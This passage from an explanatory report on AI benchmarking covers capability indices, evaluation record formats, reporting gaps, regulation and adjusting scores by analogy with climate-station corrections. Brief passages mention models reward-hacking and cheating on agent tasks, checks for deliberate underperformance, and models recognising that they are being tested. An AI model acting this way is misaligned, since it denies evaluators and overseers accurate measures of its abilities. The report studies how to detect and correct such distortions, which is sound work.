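As with METR's time horizons, anyone measuring progress should therefore compare readings from the same version of the index. This matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Both rates come from a single fit, so the change isn't caused by mixing versions. But their test for accelerations detected one in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace never changed.

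#### Keeping the old questions fixed

An alternative is to stop re-estimating the old values. Educational testers call this fixed-parameter calibration, and Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, applied it to language models in 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A group of reference models answers every question in the first benchmark, and the researchers estimate the difficulty and slopes of each question.
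2. They choose a small, varied set of these questions as anchors and keep the anchors' values fixed from then on.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate only the new questions' values, using the fixed anchors to keep them on the old scale, and choose new anchors from among them.
4. A new model answers only the anchors, and the formula predicts its score on every full benchmark.

Old scores stay fixed, and nobody has to rerun the old models. Habba and colleagues tested the method on about 400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and on a similar collection of MMLU results. With 100 anchors per benchmark, its predictions were typically within 2 to 3 points of the full score. Re-estimating everything was no more accurate. The error stayed low as they added more benchmarks, so it did not appear to build up.

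The advantage over a much simpler method was modest. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 100 questions, the predicted ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one. The simpler method, which tests each model on random questions from the new benchmark, reached 0.91. With 25 questions, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.82.

The method needs a lot of shared data. Results on the Open LLM Leaderboard became reliable only with about 100 reference models, although 25 were enough for MMLU. It would be hard to find 100 leading models with published answers to the same questions, and harder still on agent benchmarks, where one run can cost several dollars per task.

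The test was also easier than the real task. Habba and colleagues added the benchmarks in random order, whereas real benchmarks get harder over time, and each generation of models tends to be tested only on the current ones. As models improve, they will answer nearly all of the old anchors correctly, so the anchors will no longer distinguish between them. Anchors can also leak into training data. A model that has memorised them would appear more capable than it is, and the method would predict higher scores for it on every benchmark.

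Fixing the values also preserves any errors in them, so if the first reference models gave a misleading estimate of an anchor's difficulty, the mistake carries over to every later benchmark. An evaluator can guard against this by occasionally re-estimating all the values and checking how much the old models' positions on the scale change. If they hardly change, the fixed scale is probably sound, but if they change a lot, it is better to create a new version of the scale than to keep using the old one.

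### Does one number hide different kinds of ability?

The strongest reason to use a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. The ECI formula explains about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. If coding ability were unrelated to mathematical ability, one capability number per model could not predict scores that well. However, some of this agreement is easy to achieve because the data range from very weak models to very strong ones, and distinguishing GPT-5 from Claude 2 is much easier than ranking two models released in the same month.

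The formula's errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, which found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability. The other, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

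The ranking of two specialised models can depend on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose model X has an ability of 2 in coding and 1 in vision, while model Y has 1 in coding and 2 in vision. An equally weighted average of three coding benchmarks and one vision benchmark gives X 1.75 and Y 1.25. With one coding benchmark and three vision benchmarks, Y leads by the same 0.5, which is nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

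The right mix of benchmarks depends on what the user wants to know, so no formula can determine it. Ho and colleagues point out that even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the index. They suggest that users choose or weight the benchmarks to suit their purposes.

Another option is to estimate several abilities for each model, as Habba and colleagues do in their version of item response theory. This would describe Claude and Gemini models more accurately. But estimating each extra ability requires more shared results, and two models no longer have a single ranking if each is better at a different ability.

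The objection is therefore strongest against using the index to choose between current models. A company that wants a coding agent learns very little from a lead of a few ECI points and should look at coding benchmarks, ideally run in the scaffold it plans to use. Differences in what models specialize in matter less when measuring progress over several years, because the best models of 2026 are ahead of those of 2023 in coding, vision and mathematics. The estimated rate of progress still depends on which benchmarks the index includes, since models can improve much faster in coding than in vision. Publishing each model's largest departures from its predicted scores next to the index would show readers where the index is misleading.

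## What must an evaluation record contain for outsiders to check it?

Nobody can link scores from different setups without knowing the details of each setup, and most published scores come with few of those details. An evaluation record stores a result with the details needed to interpret it. Batzner and colleagues designed a common format for these records, called Every Eval Ever, and opened a public database that held about 230,000 results by May 2026.

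The detail an outsider needs depends on the kind of check. They can recalculate a score from stored marks or regrade it from stored answers (see sections 3 and 8), but to repeat the evaluation they need the full setup and access to the same model.

### The five parts of a record

Reuel and colleagues reprint a typical record, in which the company Writer tested the open model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond. An Every Eval Ever record has these parts:

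- The source: who ran the evaluation and how the result reached the database. Writer is listed as a third party because it did not develop the model. A separate field distinguishes results copied from a paper or leaderboard from results taken from an evaluation run.
- The model and how the evaluator reached it. Writer ran Kimi K2 Thinking in an inference engine called SGLang. For a model behind an API, the record should name the hosting company.
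- The settings, such as the temperature, the token limit and, for agents, the tools. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the field stays empty, because filling in a default could be wrong.
- The results, with the scale and direction of the measure. Kimi scored 0.843, or 167 of 198 questions, on a scale where higher is better. Direction matters because 0.31 could be a good score for toxicity and a poor one for programming.
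- The individual answers, in an optional file with each prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the mark. For agents, the file can include every tool call.

The optional file is the most useful part for checking a score. A separate project, OpenEval, organises its database around individual questions and has more than 225,000 questions and over 8 million responses. It also records the AI judge and any checklist used for grading. Its sample entry lists the judge only as "gpt-4o", so a reader can't tell which dated version did the grading.

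### Why keep incomplete and conflicting results?

Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a strict format would exclude most existing results. When they gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, only 23% of records included the temperature and only 27% named the hosting platform. The database therefore contains many scores that nobody could reproduce from the record alone, but users can see what is missing and filter those scores out.

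Conflicting results are kept as separate records. Both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B from section 1 are valid, and each record has its own identifier and includes the name of the harness. In a worked example, someone submits a third score without naming the harness. The checking software accepts the record with a warning, and anyone comparing harnesses can exclude it.

This leaves users to work out which records are duplicates. The software flags two records as likely duplicates if the model, benchmark, measure and evaluator all match. So if one company copies another's score and the contributor lists the copier as the evaluator, the copy could pass as an independent result.

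Nobody may overwrite an accepted record. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one is linked to it. A result submitted in error is marked as retracted, with a reason, but stays in the database so that others can still repeat analyses that used it. NOAA keeps a similar log for its Climate Data Records.

In another worked example, an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated harness. The database's maintainers keep the score, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result. This preserves the evidence, but the maintainers don't decide which score is right, so a reader who needs one number still has to choose. The procedure was untested when Batzner and colleagues described it, because no such dispute had yet arisen.

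### Rerunning HELM's published results

Batzner and colleagues tested whether such records can explain a failed reproduction by rerunning three small open models on 14 HELM benchmarks. They converted HELM's official results and their own to the common format, then compared the scores question by question. They matched questions using a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt and the correct answer that changes if either changes.

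The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three were on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both versions had 1,000 examples with the same numbering, but none of the examples were the same. A newer version of the data-processing library pandas had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed picked different products. Matching the examples by number would have meant comparing answers to different questions.

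The largest disagreement among the matched results came from the model Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. HELM's official records contained empty answers and a score of zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly higher. Pythia had started its official answers with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the end of the answer. The official run had apparently used the hosting company Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software. The researchers could see the empty answers in the shared records, but they had to consult HELM's own files and source code to explain them.

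On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed for each model. The models chose their words partly at random, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a question has probability *p* of being marked correct in any one run, two independent runs agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, where *p̄* is the mean probability, this becomes

$$\text{agreement} = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

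Suppose a model scores 10% overall. If it has a 10% chance of getting each question right, two runs will agree on 82% of questions on average. If it always gets the same tenth of the questions right, they will agree on all of them. Random variation between runs can therefore be enough to produce 92% agreement. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official files kept one answer per question and the rerun kept five.

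Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not tell whether they came from the model file, its numerical precision or the software that ran it.

HELM was relatively easy to check because its official files include the prompts and answers, and each question in the test needed only one response. Most evaluators publish far less, and agent runs are harder to repeat. Even complete settings may not be enough. In *SafetyRepro*, three packages with the same nominal settings gave scores more than 20 points apart, so a record also needs the exact version of the code.

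### What do published results leave out?

Reuel and colleagues did their audit (see section 1) with Evaluation Cards, a tool that displays records from Every Eval Ever next to descriptions of the benchmarks. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked for two basic settings, temperature and maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on a run.

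Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these settings. None of the agent results included a plan or limits. The audit had scores from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

These figures probably overstate how much evaluators failed to publish. Many of the records come from leaderboards and other published tables, and software that copies a table can miss a temperature given in a footnote. Some reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature. The audit better shows how rarely a user can find the settings without going back to the original source.

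The audit's figure for benchmark documentation needs even more caution. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 expected fields, or 10.7%. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had been matched with an automatically generated description. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The low median therefore seems to show mainly that most benchmarks had not been matched with a description.

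#### How often do reporters disagree?

As section 1 noted, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had only one reporter. Only 181 groups had several reporters, and 51.9% of those had a gap of more than 5% of the scale. The audit also found such a gap in just 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, but that rate has a different denominator. The 51.9% rate is the better guide to how often directly comparable scores disagree.

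Chance can produce a gap of 5% even when two evaluations were run identically. If the standard error of the gap between two runs on GPQA-Diamond is 3.5 points, as estimated in section 1, a gap of more than 5 points would occur by chance about 15% of the time. On a benchmark with 14,000 questions, a 3-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the audit would not flag it.

Name matching adds further uncertainty. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand, their software had identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. Mistaking two benchmarks for one creates false disagreements, while treating one benchmark as two makes it look as though only one source reported each score.

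### Which model was tested?

The same model can appear under several names. Every Eval Ever's list of the most evaluated models has 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which rank seventh and eighth. Combined, they would rank second, just ahead of GPT-4.

One name can also cover several models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the audit lists two scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones.

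Evaluation Cards stores a model's identity in several fields. For a result from the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, it stores the general name, the version date and the name exactly as the evaluator wrote it. A reader can then look up results for all versions of GPT-4o or only that one. But the software also groups quantised copies of an open model with the original, which can hide a difference in performance.

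The best-known case of confusion over which model was tested involves LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to win votes. LMArena later added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

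LMArena's name for the tested model ended in "03-26-Experimental". A careful reader would have noticed the difference if the record gave the full name, but software that removed the ending to tidy up the list would have treated the two models as one.

Even a dated model name is reliable only if the company leaves the model unchanged. An evaluator can publish a hash of an open model's weights, which identifies them exactly. If the model is behind an API, outsiders can at best track its token probabilities over time and look for shifts (see section 2).

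### Can outsiders check evidence that stays private?

The file of individual answers usually includes the questions and the correct answers, which can end up in later models' training data once they are public. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, therefore recommends keeping part of each test private and comparing models' scores on the public and private parts.

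The private part has to be large for this to work. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 400 questions into two halves and publishes one. If a model scores 80% on the public half and 70% on the private half, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, which chance can't easily explain. If only 50 of the 400 questions were private, the same gap would be 1.5 standard errors and could well be chance. ISED gives another reason to hold back a large share: developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

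Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as questions about building weapons or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. ISED suggests giving the public a general description, trusted institutions more detail, and developers whatever they need to fix the problem. Three approaches let outsiders check at least part of this private evidence:

| Approach | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust |
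|---|---|---|
| A trusted third party runs the test | Whether an independent evaluator gets a similar score | That the third party is competent and independent |
| The evaluator seals the log | Whether anyone changed the log afterwards | That the log was honest and complete |
| The evaluator releases a sample | The quality of the released questions and answers | That the rest are similar |

Governments have started to act as third parties. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data only NIST holds. The programme will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A private test can still leak if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the questions pass through them. A developer may also have access to a test that is kept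 from the public, as with FrontierMath, where OpenAI had access to most of the solutions it had commissioned.

Developers sometimes give chosen evaluators more evidence than they publish. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, see its models' reasoning. Seeing the reasoning helps them judge whether a model deliberately underperformed, but OpenAI decides who gets access.

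An evaluator can seal a log by publishing a hash of the file along with the score and keeping the file private. If an auditor later receives the file, a matching hash shows that nobody has altered it. Every Eval Ever has a field for a hash of the answers file. But an evaluator could run a test ten times, seal every log and reveal only the one with the best score. Registering the number of runs in advance would make this harder. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, but that field was empty for every benchmark in the audit.

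Small samples reveal only common faults. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a random sample of five tasks has a 41% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance. The evaluator should not choose the sample, since it could pick the tasks that look best. Combining the approaches addresses this, because the evaluator seals the complete log before a third party picks the entries to inspect.

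### What do the rules require?

Official guidance asks evaluators to report the setup but doesn't oblige them to. NIST published its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, and following it is voluntary. In November NIST asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses the US government's new abbreviation for AI. ISED's post, which describes its proposals as consistent with NIST's earlier draft, asks evaluators to disclose at least these things:

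- the purpose of the evaluation
- the method
- the model version and settings
- the uncertainty and limitations
- any conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators is more detailed about agents. OpenAI asks evaluators for the scaffold (which it calls the harness), the tools, the reasoning setting, and the budget in turns, tokens, retries, time and money. These affect an agent's score more than temperature does. But the list is for third parties, while the audit found the biggest gaps in developers' reports on their own models.

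US state laws require less detail. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't specify which settings to report. Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

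The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for third parties to replicate them. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a full evaluation record. Developers who sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the office asks, which matters because five samples will often miss a fault. The code covers evaluations of systemic risk in the most capable models, and the full reports go to the regulator. None of these rules require a company that advertises a new model's score on a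 coding benchmark to publish the evaluation setup.

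## When is it right to adjust a published result?

An evaluation record can preserve a score exactly as someone published it, but evaluators often have good reasons to change the number later. They may be doing any of four things, and readers need different information about each:

| What the evaluator does | Example | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects an error | METR removed a faulty penalty from its curve fitting | What was wrong, which results it affected, and the old and new figures |
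| Removes a measurement effect | NOAA added 0.12 degrees to buoy readings to match them to ships | The original figure, the size of the adjustment, its uncertainty, and the overlap it came from |
| Changes what is measured | METR added harder tasks to its suite | A new version label, and results for some models under both versions |
| Drops a result | UAH left out the satellite NOAA-19 from 2021 onward | The reason, whether the rule existed before anyone saw the result, and the outcome with the result included |

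Calling a change a correction implies that the old figure was wrong. METR's faulty penalty did make its old figure wrong, but the buoys and ships in NOAA's record were both working normally and gave different readings. Likewise, switching to harder tasks doesn't show that the old scores were wrong.

The same change can belong in different rows of the table, depending on the rules already in place. When METR disallowed GPT-5.4's reward hacks, it was correcting errors, because its usual rule already counted hacks as failures. An evaluator who introduced that rule only after seeing the scores would be changing what the benchmark measures, and should report every model's scores with and without the rule.

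One revision can also combine several kinds of change, as METR's did in January 2026. Readers who saw only the old and new time horizons could not have told how much each change contributed to the difference.

Removing a measurement effect is the riskiest adjustment, because the evaluator has to estimate how large the effect was. Climate scientists have made such adjustments for over a century and have developed a way to test whether their methods work.

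### Testing adjustment methods on planted faults

Weather stations move, get new thermometers and change the hour of their readings. Each change can make the temperature record jump. In Western countries, a station's record jumps about once every 15 to 20 years, often by as much as the warming of the whole 20th century. Most adjustment methods compare a station with its neighbours. If only one station's record jumps, the cause is probably a change at that station and not the weather.

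Real records can't show how well this works, because nobody knows the true temperatures. A European project called HOME therefore made artificial records, which *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) describes. The main set imitated networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations over 100 years. Victor Venema inserted about five jumps into each station's record, with sizes that had a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees Celsius. In some networks, almost a third of the stations had a jump at the same time, as happens when a weather service replaces its equipment. Venema also added gaps, isolated wrong readings and slow drifts like those a growing city causes.

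Each network got its own random long-term trend, so teams could not do well by adjusting towards the warming they expected. Venema produced the data alone and kept the true temperatures secret until the deadline. Teams sent in 25 sets of corrected records, using 13 methods. The table gives the typical error in the temperature trend for some of the entries that covered every network, in degrees per century:

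| Method | Single station | Average of a network |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PRODIGE (monthly version) | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| MASH | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| NOAA's method for US stations | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| ACMANT | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| PMFred, without neighbouring stations | 2.52 | 1.15 |

The best methods removed more than 70% of the error at single stations. PMFred, which used only each station's own record, more than doubled that error, even though it rarely flagged a jump in a year that had none. A low rate of false alarms therefore did not make its adjustments safe.

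ACMANT, a program for correcting climate station records, almost halved the error at single stations but made the network averages less accurate. Its developer, Peter Domonkos, later changed how it chose comparison stations, because correcting station A with station B and then B with A can introduce a bias. Similarly, an AI evaluator's adjustments could make most models' scores more accurate but distort the measured rate of progress across models.

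Results also depended on who ran the method. A first-time user of MASH had a typical station error of 0.57, compared with 0.35 for the method's developers, although the first-time user covered only 8 of the 15 networks. Venema and colleagues conclude that training is very important.

#### Why the secrecy matters

After the deadline, Domonkos submitted an improved version of ACMANT. Its error at single stations fell from 0.63 to 0.23, lower than that of any complete blind entry. But by then Domonkos had seen the true temperatures and tuned the method on them, so nobody could tell how much of the gain would carry over to new data.

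A later test suggests that some of it did. Venema's *New paper* (2021) describes a comparison of automatic methods on 1,900 artificial networks. Domonkos's method did best on both single stations and regional averages, while NOAA's was best at removing errors that affect many stations at about the same time. HOME had also found a clear advantage for methods designed to handle several jumps in one record, but the larger test did not confirm it.

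HOME had weaknesses of its own. The organisers did not fix the scoring measures in advance, and the ranking depended on which measure they used. They also dropped 5 of the 20 networks during the analysis because the real data behind them still contained faults. People who had not entered did the final processing, which limited the scope for favouritism.

### Do the methods favour one answer?

NOAA's method has had a more detailed test, because the US record is politically contentious. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, identified 17 points in the method where a programmer had to make a judgment. They ran the standard version and 100 versions with randomly chosen settings on eight artificial copies of the US network. Thorne planted the faults in the artificial data and kept them secret from Williams and Menne,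 who had developed the method.

One artificial record had no faults. A method that finds patterns in noise would have altered its trend, but none of the versions noticeably changed the national average. In other records, the faults pushed mostly in one direction, exaggerating the warming in some and hiding it in others. In both cases, every version moved the trend towards the truth, though usually not far enough.

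The standard version removed more than 95% of the error in the easier of these records. Venema notes in an earlier post on the same blog that about half the error remained in the hardest, where faults occurred every ten years on average and were mostly small. Undetected jumps tend to shift the record in the same direction as the detected ones, so their effect remains. They also distort the data from the neighbouring stations that the method uses for comparison.

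Even small errors in dating the jumps leave part of the false trend in place. Venema and Ralf Lindau simulated 100-year records with five jumps each. When they gave the correction method the exact years of the jumps, it removed the false trend completely. When they shifted those years at random with a standard deviation of one year, 11% of the false trend remained. With a standard deviation of two years, 21% remained.

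Williams and colleagues then applied all the versions to the real US data for 1979 to 2010, after a separate correction for changes in the hour of observation. The trends, in degrees per decade:

| Temperature | Before | After, range of all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum | 0.179 | 0.197 to 0.307 |
| Daily minimum | 0.308 | 0.196 to 0.288 |

All the versions raised the trend in maximum temperatures and lowered the trend in minimum temperatures. This fits what scientists knew about the electronic thermometers the network adopted in the 1980s, which read lower maximums and higher minimums than the old ones. The lowered minimum trend is also good evidence against the accusation that adjustment always adds warming. The spread within each range shows how much the judgment calls matter, but it understates the uncertainty because every version shares the same basic design.

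#### The plan for a global test

The International Surface Temperature Initiative, which built the public databank described in section 7, planned to extend such tests to the whole world. Willett, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *A framework for benchmarking of homogenisation algorithm performance on the global scale*, propose artificial versions of about 32,000 station records. Developers would get the answers to some versions for practice, but not to those used for formal scoring. The station histories would list some of the planted faults, leave out others, and include a few changes that had no effect on temperature.

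They suggest scoring each method by how much of the trend error it removes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{adjusted trend} - \text{faulty trend}}{\text{true trend} - \text{faulty trend}}$$

A perfect method scores 100%. One that overcorrects scores more than 100%, and one that moves the trend in the wrong direction scores below zero. For a record without faults, the denominator is zero, so the organisers would have to measure how far each method moved the trend instead.

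Willett and colleagues proposed repeating the exercise with new data about every three years, because developers who keep using the same artificial records may tune their methods to them. Progress has been slower than that, and in 2018 *The error worlds of the global benchmarks* still described the global test as future work.

### A blind test for AI evaluation logs

AI evaluators could test their own adjustment methods in the same way. The following design is a proposal:

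1. The organisers run about 40 open models of different ages in one reference setup and store every output. These scores serve as the truth.
2. They create several faulty histories in which the setup changes partway through. In one, a new AI judge grades the later models. In others, the token limit rises, the scaffold changes or failed runs disappear from the total. One history has no faults.
3. They write a change log for each history that omits some changes and lists others that had no effect.
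4. Teams receive the logs, including a few models tested both before and after each change. They return adjusted scores, error ranges and an estimated rate of progress.
5. The organisers score the entries by rules they published in advance, and then release the true scores.

Suppose the models' average score really rose by 20 points over two years, but a stricter judge made the rise look like 12 points. A team that reports a rise of 18 points has a recovery of (18 − 12) / (20 − 12), or 75%. A team that reports 24 points has overshot, with a recovery of 150%.

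The organisers would have to produce the faults by rerunning or regrading the models. HOME could add half a degree to every reading after a certain date, but subtracting 5 points from every model's score would make the test far too easy, because a real change of scaffold helps some models and hurts others. The organisers would also have to stop teams from finding the answers by rerunning the models themselves. Using privately modified copies of open models would prevent this, but would make the test somewhat less realistic.

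It would be most useful to vary the number of models tested in both setups. A Swiss study that Venema describes did the equivalent with weather stations. Adjustment removed a clear error in the trend when the researchers used all of Switzerland's stations, but could not when they thinned the network to the density of Peru's. A similar study of AI evaluations could show whether 5 shared models are enough to convert scores between scaffolds, or whether even 20 are too few.

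The test would cover only the kinds of fault its organisers had thought of, and open models may react differently from the leading closed ones. But if a method failed the test, evaluators would still have a strong reason not to use it on real scores.

### Uneven scrutiny

A sound correction method can still bias the published record if people apply it only to results they dislike. Suppose that errors make 10 out of 100 published scores too high by 10 points and another 10 too low by 10 points, so the average error is zero. An evaluator who investigates only surprisingly high scores fixes the ones that are too high and leaves the ones that are too low. Every correction is right, but the average score is now 1 point too low.

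The satellite dispute was open to this suspicion. UAH's record attracted a lot of attention because it showed surprisingly little warming, and several of the errors that rivals found in it had hidden some warming. UAH's supporters could fairly ask whether anyone was looking as hard for errors in the opposite direction. Some scientists were doing so, and the NOAA team at STAR, whose record had shown the fastest warming of the three, later lowered its trend sharply.

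#### Rescoring only the leading model

Suppose model A scores 82% on an agent benchmark and model B scores 80%. Reviewers read only A's transcripts, because it is in first place, find that 5% of its successes were cheats, and lower its score to 78%. B now leads. But if 5% of B's successes were also cheats, its score should be 76%, and A should still lead.

If a developer looks for faulty tests only among its own model's failures and repairs them only for that model, the comparison with other models is no longer fair, even if each repair is justified. For example, if 20 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject correct work, repairing them for one model can raise its score by up to 4 percentage points.

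It makes sense to check the top-scoring model first, because its score is more likely than the others to have been raised by an error and people rely on it most. Starting with a suspicious result is reasonable, provided that the evaluator then checks every model that the same fault could have affected. If there are too many transcripts to read, reviewers can read an equal random sample from each of the top models, without seeing the models' names.

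A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 4 of 50 sampled successes are cheats, the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. Finding 4 cheats in A's sample and 2 in B's would therefore not justify changing their order.

#### Estimating a score for a retired model

An evaluator moves a benchmark to a new setup and wants to keep a retired model in the series. The model scored 46% in the old setup. Ten other models have run in both setups. They score 6 points lower on average in the new one, and the drop has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. The retired model's estimated score in the new setup is therefore 40%.

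Adjusting the score is better than leaving it at 46% if the shared models are typical and chance errors in the scores are small. Under those conditions, the typical error is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points, without the adjustment and 5 × √(1 + 1/10), or 5.2 points, with it. The adjusted estimate's 95% range still runs from roughly 30% to 50%. If the average difference between the setups were only 1 point instead of 6, the typical error would be 5.1 points without an adjustment and 5.2 with one, so the evaluator would gain nothing by adjusting.

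An estimate this rough can help show a trend over several years. It should not determine the retired model's rank, and a table should mark it as an estimate, with the original 46% beside it. For its stitched trend, METR instead kept the old results for models it could not rerun, and said so.

The choice of shared models can introduce uneven scrutiny. In the CORE-Bench example in section 9, the predicted score depended heavily on which Claude model served as the link. Someone who wants progress to look fast can pick the link that lowers the old model's score. Choosing the method before calculating any scores, and applying it to every retired model, removes much of that freedom. The shared models also tend to be newer than the retired one. If the new setup relies on skills that older models lack, the adjustment may be wrong for the retired models that need it.

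### How far does the climate comparison hold?

The air at a given place and time has one temperature, so climate scientists who remove a measurement effect are trying to get closer to that temperature. A model has a score only under a particular setup, so an AI evaluator can only convert a result from one setup to another. Somebody has to choose the reference setup, and the choice can favour one company's models.

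Many methods for correcting weather-station records adjust old readings to match the station's latest instruments, even if the earlier readings were more accurate, because their purpose is to measure change and not the exact temperature. AI evaluators could likewise use a current setup as the reference without claiming that it is the best one.

A second difference, which is harder to work around, is that a test can change how models behave, whereas measuring the air does not change how the air behaves. Developers can train a model on a published test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. A score can therefore rise because of the test's own influence on the models, and comparing scaffolds or graders would not remove that effect. New private questions can help to detect it, but only until they leak.

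AI developers also publish many of the scores for their own products, and they can choose which setup to tune, which runs to publish and which errors to look for. The UAH and RSS teams, which measured atmospheric temperature from satellites, had reputations to defend, and their results had political consequences, but they were not evaluating a product they sold.

Climate scientists can also compare ordinary weather stations with a few carefully maintained ones, such as those in the US Climate Reference Network. AI evaluation has no equivalent, because even a careful benchmark run by a trusted laboratory produces a score specific to that laboratory's setup.

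Even in climate science, adjustment works only where measurements from neighbouring stations move together. When Austrian scientists and Venema tested methods for correcting daily humidity data, they achieved almost no improvement, because humidity depends heavily on local conditions and so varies too much between stations. Benchmark scores may behave more like humidity than temperature. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold moved the scores of two successive Claude Opus models in opposite directions. If the scores of such closely related models don't move together, statistical adjustment will often fail for AI evaluations.

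In other ways, AI evaluators are better off than climate scientists, who can't go back and measure the air of 1987 with a better instrument. Evaluators can rerun an open model in a new setup if they have its weights, and they can put stored answers through a new grader. They can also change one part of a setup at a time and measure the effect, whereas climate scientists mostly have to infer the effect of an old instrument change from records at nearby stations.

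Trends in AI capability are also easier to see than trends in climate. Faults at a weather station can shift its readings by as much as a century of warming. METR's January revision changed individual models' time horizons by up to 57%, while time horizons grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. No plausible adjustment would turn that growth into a decline. Adjustments matter much more for ranking two models released in the same month, but both are usually still available to rerun.

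The hardest cases are closed models that their developers have withdrawn, because evaluators can no longer run them. If the scaffold or token limit has since changed, evaluators can only give a rough estimate of the new score or report the old one with a note on how it was measured.
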